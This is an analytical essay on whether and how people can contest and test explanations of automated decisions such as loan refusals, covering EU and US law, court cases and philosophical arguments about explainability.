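Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of "high debt", and the applicant suspects that the model really used her postcode. Before she can prove it, she has to confirm that a model was involved, see what information it had about her, and get the bank to state its reasons. She also has to know what method produced those reasons and have a way to run the model on altered versions of her file. She needs someone who can choose sensible alterations and interpret the results.

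| What she needs | In the EU | In the US, before she sues | In the US, during a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model was used | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | No general federal duty | Yes, if the judge allows discovery |
| The inputs | Her personal data | Her credit report, but not the bank's whole file | The bank's file on her |
| The stated reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The method behind the reasons | A description of it | No | Often, on condition that she keeps it secret |
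| A way to rerun the model | No express right | No | Possible, if the judge orders it |
| Someone able to do it | Nobody has to provide one | Nobody has to provide one | Usually at her own expense |

### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. One exception applies when a company needs such a decision to enter into a contract. The company must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision, under Article 22(3).

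Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and that scholars have disagreed about whether the regulation gives a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

Credit agencies could once get around both articles by arguing that they only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank might then have to account for the decision, but it usually didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the applicant could therefore have been left with nobody who was both able and obliged to inform her.

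The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in the SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Applicants may find the ruling harder to use if their bank often lends to people with low scores. The ruling determines who owes the applicant an explanation but does not give her a way to test it.

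A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company responsible for the assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

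Because of the word "actually", a plausible reason that the model didn't use can't meet this standard. The court also suggested telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the company would normally produce by rerunning its model.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU did not require the company to let the customer do the same. She receives a description that should be faithful, but she can't check it herself. The issue was at least before the court, since the keywords at the head of the judgment include verifying the accuracy of the information provided.

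The customer's best chance of getting the explanation tested may come from the court's approach to trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. An authority that has the model or its documentation could rerun her application, although the ruling doesn't require it to.

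The right to human intervention won't necessarily help either. The experiments with data scientists and clinicians suggest that a bank employee who rereads the same explanation will probably miss an error in it. The employee could detect an error by changing the postcode and rerunning the application.

A change that the European Commission proposed in a package of amendments to EU digital law might also have weakened Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change.

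### A new right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, people applying for consumer credit in the EU should also have rights under a revised directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. The directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that this is a lower threshold than the GDPR's, which is met only when a decision is solely automated. A bank therefore can't avoid the directive just by having a loan officer approve what the model recommends.

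Under Article 18(8), as Lawplayer reproduces it, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the bank her view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision.

For the refused applicant, this is probably the most useful of the European rights. If she tells the bank that the debt belongs to someone else, a proper review would mean correcting the file and running the model again. But the bank conducts the review itself, and the article doesn't require it to try the changes she suggests or to show her the new score. She may receive only a second explanation that she can't test.

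### When does Article 86 of the AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those in the critical infrastructure category. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

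It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk systems. The amended timetable, Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the delayed sections and won't apply to them until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

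The applicant can reply that a bank doesn't need technical standards or national authorities to tell her what part a model played in refusing her. Their late arrival is the reason given for the delay in the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The legislators could also have postponed Article 86 by name, but they didn't. Her reading seems the better one, but she can't rely on it until a court or the Commission confirms it.

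Even then, Article 86 may add little to her case, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. It is more useful when a human makes the final decision with help from AI, because the GDPR may not cover that. Article 86 doesn't cover most diagnostic software, because medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, whose rules now start in August 2028.

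Article 86 also lets her receive an explanation but gives her no way to test it. BEUC wants the Commission to link Article 86 to Article 85, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. The explanation would have to contain enough detail to reveal a possible violation, which the authority could then investigate. If a company refuses to explain a decision, BEUC also wants it to give reasons for the refusal within a short deadline.

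This would be a sensible division of work, because an authority can have the staff and legal powers that an applicant lacks. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had not yet appointed one. Consumer organisations can help in the meantime. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026.

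### What a regulator can do with many complaints

In the largest recent case, 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights group. Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced that the Dutch authority had fined the company for making these decisions without human involvement and for not telling drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed.

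No individual driver had to hire an expert or prove what the software had done. But the incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for a decision that still isn't final, and a fine doesn't correct the explanations they were given. The authority also didn't have to decide whether Uber's stated reasons were faithful, since the alleged violation was that software had made the decisions and Uber hadn't properly informed the drivers.

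### Discovery in an American lawsuit

A US applicant has a right to accurate reasons, as described in the section on loan notices, but she normally has to sue before she can examine the bank's model. She can get evidence about the model in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But her complaint must first contain enough facts to make her claim plausible, and she may need evidence about the model to do that.

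If she succeeds, the federal rules let her ask to inspect and test material the bank controls. The request has to be proportionate to what is at stake, so a demand for the bank's source code and training data over a $5,000 loan would probably fail. Her lawyer should probably first ask the bank to rerun her application with 20 changes her expert has chosen, because that would take the bank very little effort and address her claim more directly.

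### Can a defendant confront a machine?

Criminal defendants also have a Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court has applied this right to human analysts. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that prosecutors can't avoid the right by having a substitute expert relay an absent analyst's statements as the basis for an opinion. If a data scientist prepared a SHAP report for use at a trial, the prosecution would probably have to call that person to testify.

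Federal appeals courts have held that data a machine generates by itself is not a statement by a witness. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for example, a court treated a location marker that Google Earth had placed automatically as the program's work, so nobody had to testify to it as their own statement. The New York appeals court that identified TrueAllele's developer as the speaker was trying to apply a rule made for people to such software.

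Cross-examination might not reveal much even if the developer came to court, because a developer can sincerely believe that an explanation method works and be wrong about a particular defendant. In a 2017 article, *Machine Testimony*, Andrea Roth argued that machine evidence needs other safeguards, including access to the software before trial and a chance to test it. A person contesting an explanation would probably learn more from testing the model than from questioning its developer.

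The right is also narrow. It applies to criminal trials, but courts generally don't extend it to sentencing, and a borrower suing a bank can't use it.

### Due process against government algorithms

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking someone's liberty or property without due process, which usually includes notice and a fair chance to respond. Some of the most successful US challenges to algorithms have relied on this right. Loomis lost a due process claim over his risk score, but people challenging decisions about jobs and benefits have done better.

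Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its calculations secret, and neither the teachers nor their expert could reproduce a score. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, finding that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

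The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secret calculations. He reasoned that if their secrecy makes a fair process impossible, the remedy is to stop using them for such decisions. This remedy avoids a dispute over source code, because the company keeps its secret and the government has to find another basis for its decision. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that they could not verify. But only one of the teachers' constitutional claims had survived, and because of the settlement, no court made a final ruling on it.

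In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged the formula that set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme. When some budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit revealed that the formula was a spreadsheet built on poor data, after the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as unusable. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, and required the state to test it regularly.

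An accurate explanation of how the formula treated one person would not have fixed the Idaho tool, because the formula itself was faulty. The claimants needed to see how the state had built it. Their case took more than four years to reach that ruling and involved lawyers from a civil liberties organisation and several experts.

These cases don't help someone refused a loan by a private bank, since due process restricts only the government. They also apply only if the person already has something to lose, such as a job or a benefit.

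### Which state laws are in force?

Several states have begun to fill this gap with laws on automated decisions, and two of the most relevant are in force as of early December 2026. Since July 2025, Minnesota residents have been able to question the result when a company's automated profiling leads to a significant decision about them. The company must give its reason and, if feasible, tell them what they could have done to get a different result. They can also see the data it used, correct mistakes and have the decision reconsidered. Connecticut introduced a similar but narrower right in July 2026.

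Other rules are due to start on 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulations will require many companies that use automated technology for significant decisions to explain, on request, the technology's logic and how it affected the person asking. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026. The new law provides for an explanation of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review.

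Minnesota's duty to describe what would have changed the result resembles the CJEU's suggestion and helps a challenger more than a list of factors does. None of these laws gives her a right to run the model herself. Privacy laws of this kind also commonly exempt information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the new state right may not apply to a refused loan applicant's bank.

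### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Developers often object that letting outsiders examine their software would help competitors. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, which would let companies withhold relevant evidence from the defence. She points out that defendants aren't business rivals, and that a judge can protect a company by limiting who sees the material and how they use it. She therefore thinks a privilege would allow more secrecy than companies need to protect their business, at the expense of people who might go to prison.

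In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, the DNA program described earlier, and the defence wanted to inspect its source code before the judge decided whether to admit the results. The developer answered that many studies had validated the program, that he had published its mathematics and that anyone could test it without the code. He also estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection under strict conditions, including a $1 million liability for an expert who mishandled the material.

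The appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order, which restricts how people use confidential evidence. It accepted that defendants must show a specific need and that companies deserve protection, but it did not let validation studies replace independent scrutiny.

An earlier case suggests that it was right. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to let a defence expert examine the code of its own DNA program. The expert found an undisclosed function that could drop some of the data from the calculation. The laboratory maintained that the results were sound, but the defence could not have raised the issue without seeing the code.

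The developers' reply is stronger when the dispute is about an explanation, because an expert can test the explanation by rerunning the program, without reading its code. Code is more useful for finding bugs, or for checking that the program in court is the one that produced the result. A defendant who asks for both the code and the ability to run the program has a better case if she can explain why she needs each.

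### Protective orders, independent testers and research licences

A protective order gives the challenger's own expert access, so the expert can choose tests that the developer would prefer to avoid. The main drawback is that the expert usually can't share the findings with anyone else. In the New York case, other defendants couldn't read the expert's findings in full until 2017, when ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order. Unless the order is lifted, every challenger has to pay for the same discovery again.

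An independent tester, such as a public laboratory or a court-appointed expert, can examine the model once and report to everyone. This costs less per case and keeps the model hidden from the lender's rivals. But the tester may never try the one change that matters to a particular applicant, so applicants should be able to request specific tests. Someone would also have to retest the model each time the lender updates it.

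A research licence lets academics run the software outside any lawsuit. They have time for large studies, such as planted-answer tests that would give courts an error rate for an explanation method. But the developer chooses who receives a licence and may restrict what they publish. A study of the method also can't show what happened in one person's case.

For the refused applicant, an independent tester who accepts her requests seems the best of the three options. A protective order makes more sense for a defendant facing years in prison, because the expense is easier to justify and the prosecution has already chosen to rely on the software.

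### Designing a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the US should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating the systems in advance. They classify such rights by whether they consist of precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they provide only a procedure or also guarantee substantive protection.

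US credit card law sets precise rules for disputes. A customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days must get an acknowledgement within 30 days and an answer within two billing cycles. The law also defines which mistakes count and limits what she can owe for unauthorised charges. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision, but doesn't specify deadlines, grounds or what the company must do if they are right.

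A precise rule for explanations could require a lender to keep the exact version of the model and the applicant's file for a fixed period. If the applicant disputed a reason for her refusal, the lender would have to rerun her application with up to five changes of her choice and report the results within 30 days. She wouldn't need to know anything about SHAP. If the refusal letter cited her debt, but she was still refused with the debt removed and was approved with a different postcode, she would have strong evidence that the letter was misleading.

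Lenders could object that applicants would use the reruns to learn how to get a fraudulent application approved. That risk is real if anyone can submit unlimited files, but much smaller if reruns are limited to five changes to an application already on record. A regulator could reduce it further by running the tests itself and reporting only whether they supported the stated reason. A more serious limitation is that five changes might miss a combination of inputs, or a stand-in for ethnicity spread over many of them. This individual right would therefore work best alongside audits that compare many applicants.

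### The cost of an expert

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who sues individually and wins can recover her losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and her lawyer's fees. The act doesn't mention expert fees, and US courts usually take this to mean that she pays her own expert. An expert charging $400 an hour would cost her $10,000 for 25 hours of work. Few people would rationally sue over one loan on those terms, even with a strong case.

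Poor criminal defendants can ask a court to pay for an expert, but they have to persuade the judge that they need one, sometimes before seeing what the expert would examine. Collective complaints, like the Uber drivers', spread the cost over many people. Cheap reruns would help even more, because people would have some evidence before they had to pay anyone.

### How often do challenges succeed?

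Good figures on how often people overturn the stated reason for a decision are hard to find, partly because most institutions record only whether the decision changed. Evidence from related areas suggests that few people challenge decisions, but that those who do often win.

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, a form of US public health coverage for older people, sometimes refuse to approve a treatment in advance. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of these refusals in 2023, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. People presumably appeal when they have a good case, so the reversal rate would be lower if every refusal were appealed. Not all of these refusals involved AI.

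Challenges to inputs also succeed fairly often. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with help from researchers. About 26 per cent disputed something that could have affected their credit score. Of all participants, 21 per cent got a correction, and about 5 per cent got one that raised their score enough to move them into a lower risk category. Ordinary applicants don't get this help, so the figures apply only to people who have assistance.

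A Michigan case shows how many errors can go uncorrected when a system relies on people to complain. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's software automatically accused thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings, it reversed about 93 per cent. Those people had always been entitled to appeal, but many missed their notices or received ones that explained little. The errors came to light on this scale only because the state reviewed the cases itself.

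## Should an unverified explanation ever be accepted?

An untested explanation might be true, so a court, lender or doctor who ignores it may lose useful information. How useful it is depends on how often the same explanation would appear if it were false.

### What an innocent reason proves

Suppose one lending model in ten relies on a forbidden proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. A regulator investigates a bank's model, and the bank's explanation software gives "high debt" as the reason for a refusal. Suppose the software gives an innocent reason for 95 per cent of clean models, but also for 90 per cent of models that use a forbidden proxy.

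Out of 1,000 models, 100 use the proxy and 900 do not. The software gives an innocent reason for 90 of the 100 and 855 of the 900. So 90 of the 945 models with an innocent reason, or 9.5 per cent, use the proxy. Before hearing the reason, the regulator put the chance that a model used the proxy at 10 per cent, so the reason has made almost no difference.

Now suppose the bank uses a validated method that gives an innocent reason for 95 per cent of clean models but only 10 per cent of models with the proxy. It clears 855 clean models and 10 with the proxy. The chance that a cleared model has the proxy falls to 10 in 865, or 1.2 per cent.

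Bayes' rule gives the same results. If *R* is the innocent reason, then

$$\frac{P(\text{proxy}\mid R)}{P(\text{clean}\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid\text{proxy})}{P(R\mid\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{clean})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the reason counts as evidence. A ratio of 1 means the reason is worthless as evidence, and a ratio close to 0 means it strongly favours a clean model. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for the first method and 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, for the second.

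The letter gives "high debt" as the reason in both cases, so nobody can work out the ratio from it. A vendor could also truthfully advertise that either method clears 95 per cent of clean models. But without validation, nobody knows the more important figure, which is how often the method clears a model that uses the proxy. If banks with something to hide try several methods until one gives an innocent reason, while other banks accept the first result, the ratio could even be above 1, and an innocent reason might be a slightly bad sign.

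The regulator would learn more if the untested software flagged the proxy. It does so for 10 of the 100 models that use the proxy and for 45 of the 900 that don't, so a flag raises the probability that a model uses it from 10 to 18 per cent. That is too low to justify a finding against the bank, but high enough to justify rerunning the model with a different postcode.

Interpreting an explanation from a validated method still requires knowing how common the problem is. If half of all lending models used the proxy, there would still be a 9.5 per cent chance that a model used it when the validated method gave an innocent reason.

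### Using models that people can read

One way to avoid the problem is to stop using models that need a separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

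An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a rule that predicts arrest from race could reproduce many outputs of a model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of the model's predictions rather than an explanation.

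Rudin suggests prohibiting black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold a black box in such cases would be accountable. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task, which would at least force them to try some.

A statement about a single decision, such as "The bank would have approved this application with $4,000 less debt," can be exactly true because it doesn't have to copy the whole model. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too broad, though it does apply to a simple model offered as a copy of a complicated one. Rudin objects that the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and that such statements don't help a decision-maker take account of facts the model lacks. Those are good reasons to want more information,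 but they don't make the statement false.

A more practical objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Rudin considers this trade-off a myth for most tables of meaningful data, and the results for simple recidivism models support that view. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Researchers gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data errors they noticed. As of 2018, Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

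In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour readable models for critical decisions but doubt that they can always replace large models trained on text and images. Rudin's ban would allow a black box where no equally accurate alternative exists. But people would still want to know why it reached its decisions, and someone would still have to decide what to do with untested explanations.

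### Relying on tests of the output

Another group of philosophers thinks that a well-tested system needs no explanation. Buijsman (2026) summarises their arguments before disagreeing with them in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often lacks knowledge of underlying causes, and that choosing a more explainable but less accurate system could leave patients' diseases undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a view they call computational reliabilism. They argue that if a reliable process recommends a chemotherapy dose, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose without knowing how the software calculated it.

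The reliability standard requires more than a good test score. Evidence of reliability also includes formal checks, expert knowledge and sound research practices. Buijsman gives the example of software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical accuracy test but would still fail the standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

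Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She concludes that they should consider other ways to achieve those ends, such as comparing outcomes between groups to find discrimination.

These arguments support doing without an explanation rather than accepting an unverified one. If reliability justifies trusting a diagnosis, the same standard should apply to the software that draws the heat map beside it, so a reliabilist who accepts a well-tested diagnosis should ignore an untested map.

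Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people may use it badly. In one experiment, recruiters made worse decisions with an 85 per cent accurate system than with a 75 per cent accurate one. Buijsman also argues that people need reasons in order to challenge and correct mistakes. However, Buijsman accepts that current explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, and that this argument against an opaque system fails if the system still produces better results.

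His solution is to use AI in ways that let the human explain the decision without citing how the AI works. The clinical officer in Nairobi could do this, because she referred the baby for a heart sound she had heard herself. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity in medical models as a problem insofar as it undermines two practical aims, ensuring that models work in new settings and helping clinicians make good decisions with them.

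Tests of outputs are less helpful to one person with a specific complaint, such as an applicant who thinks she was refused because of her postcode. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, evidence about a system's overall performance can't establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. To establish that, somebody has to test a claim about the applicant's own file.

### Reasons that people can act on

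Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people are owed explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests to decision-makers, adapt to the rules and contest mistakes. This matters most when institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people given the same clue would not have known they had grounds to complain if they had no lawyer in the family.

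This is a strong argument for giving people explanations, but only true ones. *The Right to Explanation* itself describes false explanations as useless or harmful, because people who act on them change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals. A loan applicant, for example, might spend two years paying off a debt that had no effect on her score.

To keep the cost reasonable, Vredenburgh would let institutions describe their rules in general terms and would give people free access to experts. An Australian welfare algorithm shows that a general description can be enough. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which led to false accusations that people with seasonal work had received too much benefit. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct their debts without knowing how the software had processed their own records.

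The approach is less reliable for a complicated model. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions can build a simpler version and test whether it gives the same outputs on new inputs. But Rudin's example of race shows that a simple rule can match a model's outputs for different reasons. Vredenburgh accepts that some descriptions will be partly inaccurate. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures when people can't learn how to meet the rules and the procedures either impose serious harms or decide what people are entitled to, but would allow more abstract explanations for high-stakes decisions that distribute benefits.

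Other philosophers deny that people generally have such a right. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that there is none in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that people want something from these explanations that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Even if they are right, that would not justify giving false reasons, since a bank with no moral duty to explain a refusal can still mislead an applicant by explaining it wrongly.

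### The "bait and switch"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explanation software is presented as giving the actual reasons for a decision but gives something else. They imagine a law school that admits students using a neural network with two inputs, college grades and admission test score. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and the school explains it with a straight line. The line fits well for students with a test score of about 165. But a student who scored 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4. She might raise her grades to 3.1, apply again and be rejected again.

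Defenders of LIME can reply that it fits a new line for each applicant, so each line should be accurate near that applicant's scores. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because no single explanation then describes how the school decides. They compare this to a woman who tells a man she never dates anyone under six feet tall, and a month later is seeing someone who is 5 feet 8. Her explanation was insincere, even though it fitted the first man's case.

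The comparison is not quite fair, because the woman broke a general rule she had stated, whereas honest reasons can differ from one person to the next. A bank might refuse one applicant because of missed payments and another because of low income, and both letters could be correct. Babic and Cohen's complaint is stronger when the bank finds a reason that fits the refusal and presents it as the one the model used. An applicant can't tell whether the bank has done this unless somebody has tested the reason.

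*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues for using imperfect explanations of predictive models in science, but it assumes that the explanations are at least partly faithful to the model and that researchers can access it. A scientist can check both conditions before relying on an explanation, whereas a refused loan applicant usually can't check either.

In their 2026 paper with Julian Savulescu, Babic and Cohen recommend asking for a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish the reasons that caused a decision from the reasons that make it acceptable. In their example, a patient wants to know why an algorithm placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They would consider whether the queue gives proper weight to need, the chance of a successful transplant and fairness between groups, rather than show him a SHAP chart. They argue that appeal judges do something similar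 when they assess a trial judge's stated reasons without investigating the judge's private motives.

This is sensible for a public system that distributes organs, because everyone can debate whether its priorities are right. It works less well when someone alleges that a decision had a forbidden cause. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. An applicant who suspects that her postcode decided her case is making a similar allegation, and a reasonable argument for refusing her wouldn't show that she was wrong. It also wouldn't satisfy a US lender's duty to give accurate reasons.

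### Do people face the same standard?

Human decision-makers also give unreliable reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe people as "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards. Courts still accept judges' stated reasons, and patients accept their doctors', without testing whether those reasons caused the decision. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people who demand much more from algorithms are applying a double standard. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also recommended holding AI to a similar standard of explanation as humans, at least for now.

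Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms. One good reason is that algorithms are easier to test. A bank can change one fact about an applicant and see within seconds whether its model's decision changes, but nobody can put a judge back in the same state of mind to test a sentence this way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems can store their inputs exactly and reproduce their results, but only if they are designed to.

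The same standard can require different amounts of testing. If everyone who relies on a reason must make the checks reasonably available to them, a bank will have to do more to verify its model's reasons than a judge does to verify her own, because the bank can run tests that she can't. The bank can't skip those tests on the grounds that the judge didn't run them.

People can also be held accountable for their reasons in ways that software can't. A lawyer can ask a loan officer why he approved a similar application the week before, and the bank can discipline him for lying. If one program makes the decision and another writes the reason, the bank should have to defend that reason itself.

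This argument is weaker if the bank can't rerun the model, perhaps because a vendor has replaced it. In that case, it is sensible to treat the software's reason as cautiously as an unsupported human one, since the unreliability of human reasons is a poor argument for trusting another unreliable source.

### Rules between acceptance and exclusion

Courts and regulators could adopt at least four compromises between accepting every untested explanation and excluding them all. The table applies each compromise to the same three untested explanations: a presentence report that attributes a defendant's high-risk rating to his failures on parole, a bank's letter that attributes a refusal to high debt, and a heat map that highlights a cloudy patch on a patient's lung scan.

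| Rule | The defendant | The applicant | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it for leads, not as grounds | Officials may use it to decide what to check, but the judge may not rely on it | The bank must rerun the model before giving debt as the reason | The doctor may look at the patch again, but may not treat it as proof of pneumonia |
| Use it only in the affected person's favour | He may rely on it to seek a lighter sentence, but the prosecutor may not rely on it | She may rely on a chart that blames her postcode, but the bank may not rely on one that blames her debt | The rule gives no clear answer |
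| Whoever relies on it must prove it | The prosecutor must prove the stated reason | The bank must prove that debt mattered, and she must prove that her postcode did | The manufacturer must test its maps before offering them as explanations |
| Require more proof when more is at stake | The standard is very high | The standard depends on the loan | The standard is high, but the doctor may have to act at once |

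An unverified explanation can be accepted as a lead to investigate, but not as grounds for a decision. This rule fits the earlier calculation, in which an untested accusation justified a rerun but not a finding. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel similarly consider explainable systems that lack full validation unsuitable for high-stakes use but potentially indispensable for exploration.

The rule should also bar ending an investigation because of an untested explanation, though such an explanation may be a reason to start one. A regulator who closes an investigation because the software gave an innocent reason has relied on that reason, even if no written decision cites it.

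People also find it difficult to treat an explanation only as a lead once they have seen it. A judge who has read that a defendant failed on parole can't easily forget it when choosing a sentence. Probation officers could solve this by checking the explanation before the judge sees it. A doctor often sees the map and the scan together, so a hospital might do better to give untested maps only to the people who maintain the software.

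One possible rule is to accept an unverified explanation only when it favours the affected person. This has some appeal in sentencing, where the state holds most of the power and a mistake can put someone in prison for years. It is harder to defend in a lawsuit over a loan. The applicant's expert could try several methods and present whichever one showed her postcode as a major factor, just as the bank could choose one that didn't. The explanation should be enough to make the bank rerun her application, but not enough for her to win, because many banks whose models didn't rely on postcode would then lose.

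In medicine, a doctor often can't tell which explanation favours the patient. A heat map that supports a diagnosis of pneumonia helps a patient who has pneumonia but could harm one who has a blood clot. When patients compete for treatment, accepting an explanation that moves one patient up the kidney waiting list also moves someone else down.

One possible rule is that whoever relies on an explanation must prove it. A bank that chose the model, profits from it and can rerun it should have to show that its stated reason for refusing a loan is true. The same rule seems fair when an applicant claims she was refused because of her postcode, but she can't run the test that would prove it. A court could order the bank to run the test for her.

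If the bank refuses, or has deleted the model, a court could assume that the missing test would have supported the applicant. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts sometimes draw inferences against a party that could have supplied missing information, and that the law can impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. The court should be more cautious if the bank kept the model for a reasonable period before deleting it and the applicant complained years later.

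If the prosecutor in the sentencing case depends on a vendor who won't allow any tests, the judge should disregard the stated reason for the risk score, even if studies support the score itself. A doctor treating a patient can't hold a hearing on who has the burden of proof, so the manufacturer has to test its maps beforehand and publish how often they are wrong.

An explanation needs more proof when more is at stake. Suppose a regulator will accept a 5 per cent chance that a model uses a forbidden proxy when it decides small loans, but only a 1 per cent chance when it influences prison sentences. In the earlier example, when the validated method gave an innocent reason, there was still a 1.2 per cent chance that the model used the proxy. That is low enough for the loans but not for the sentences. To meet the stricter limit, the method could clear no more than about 8.6 per cent of models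 that use the proxy, instead of 10 per cent.

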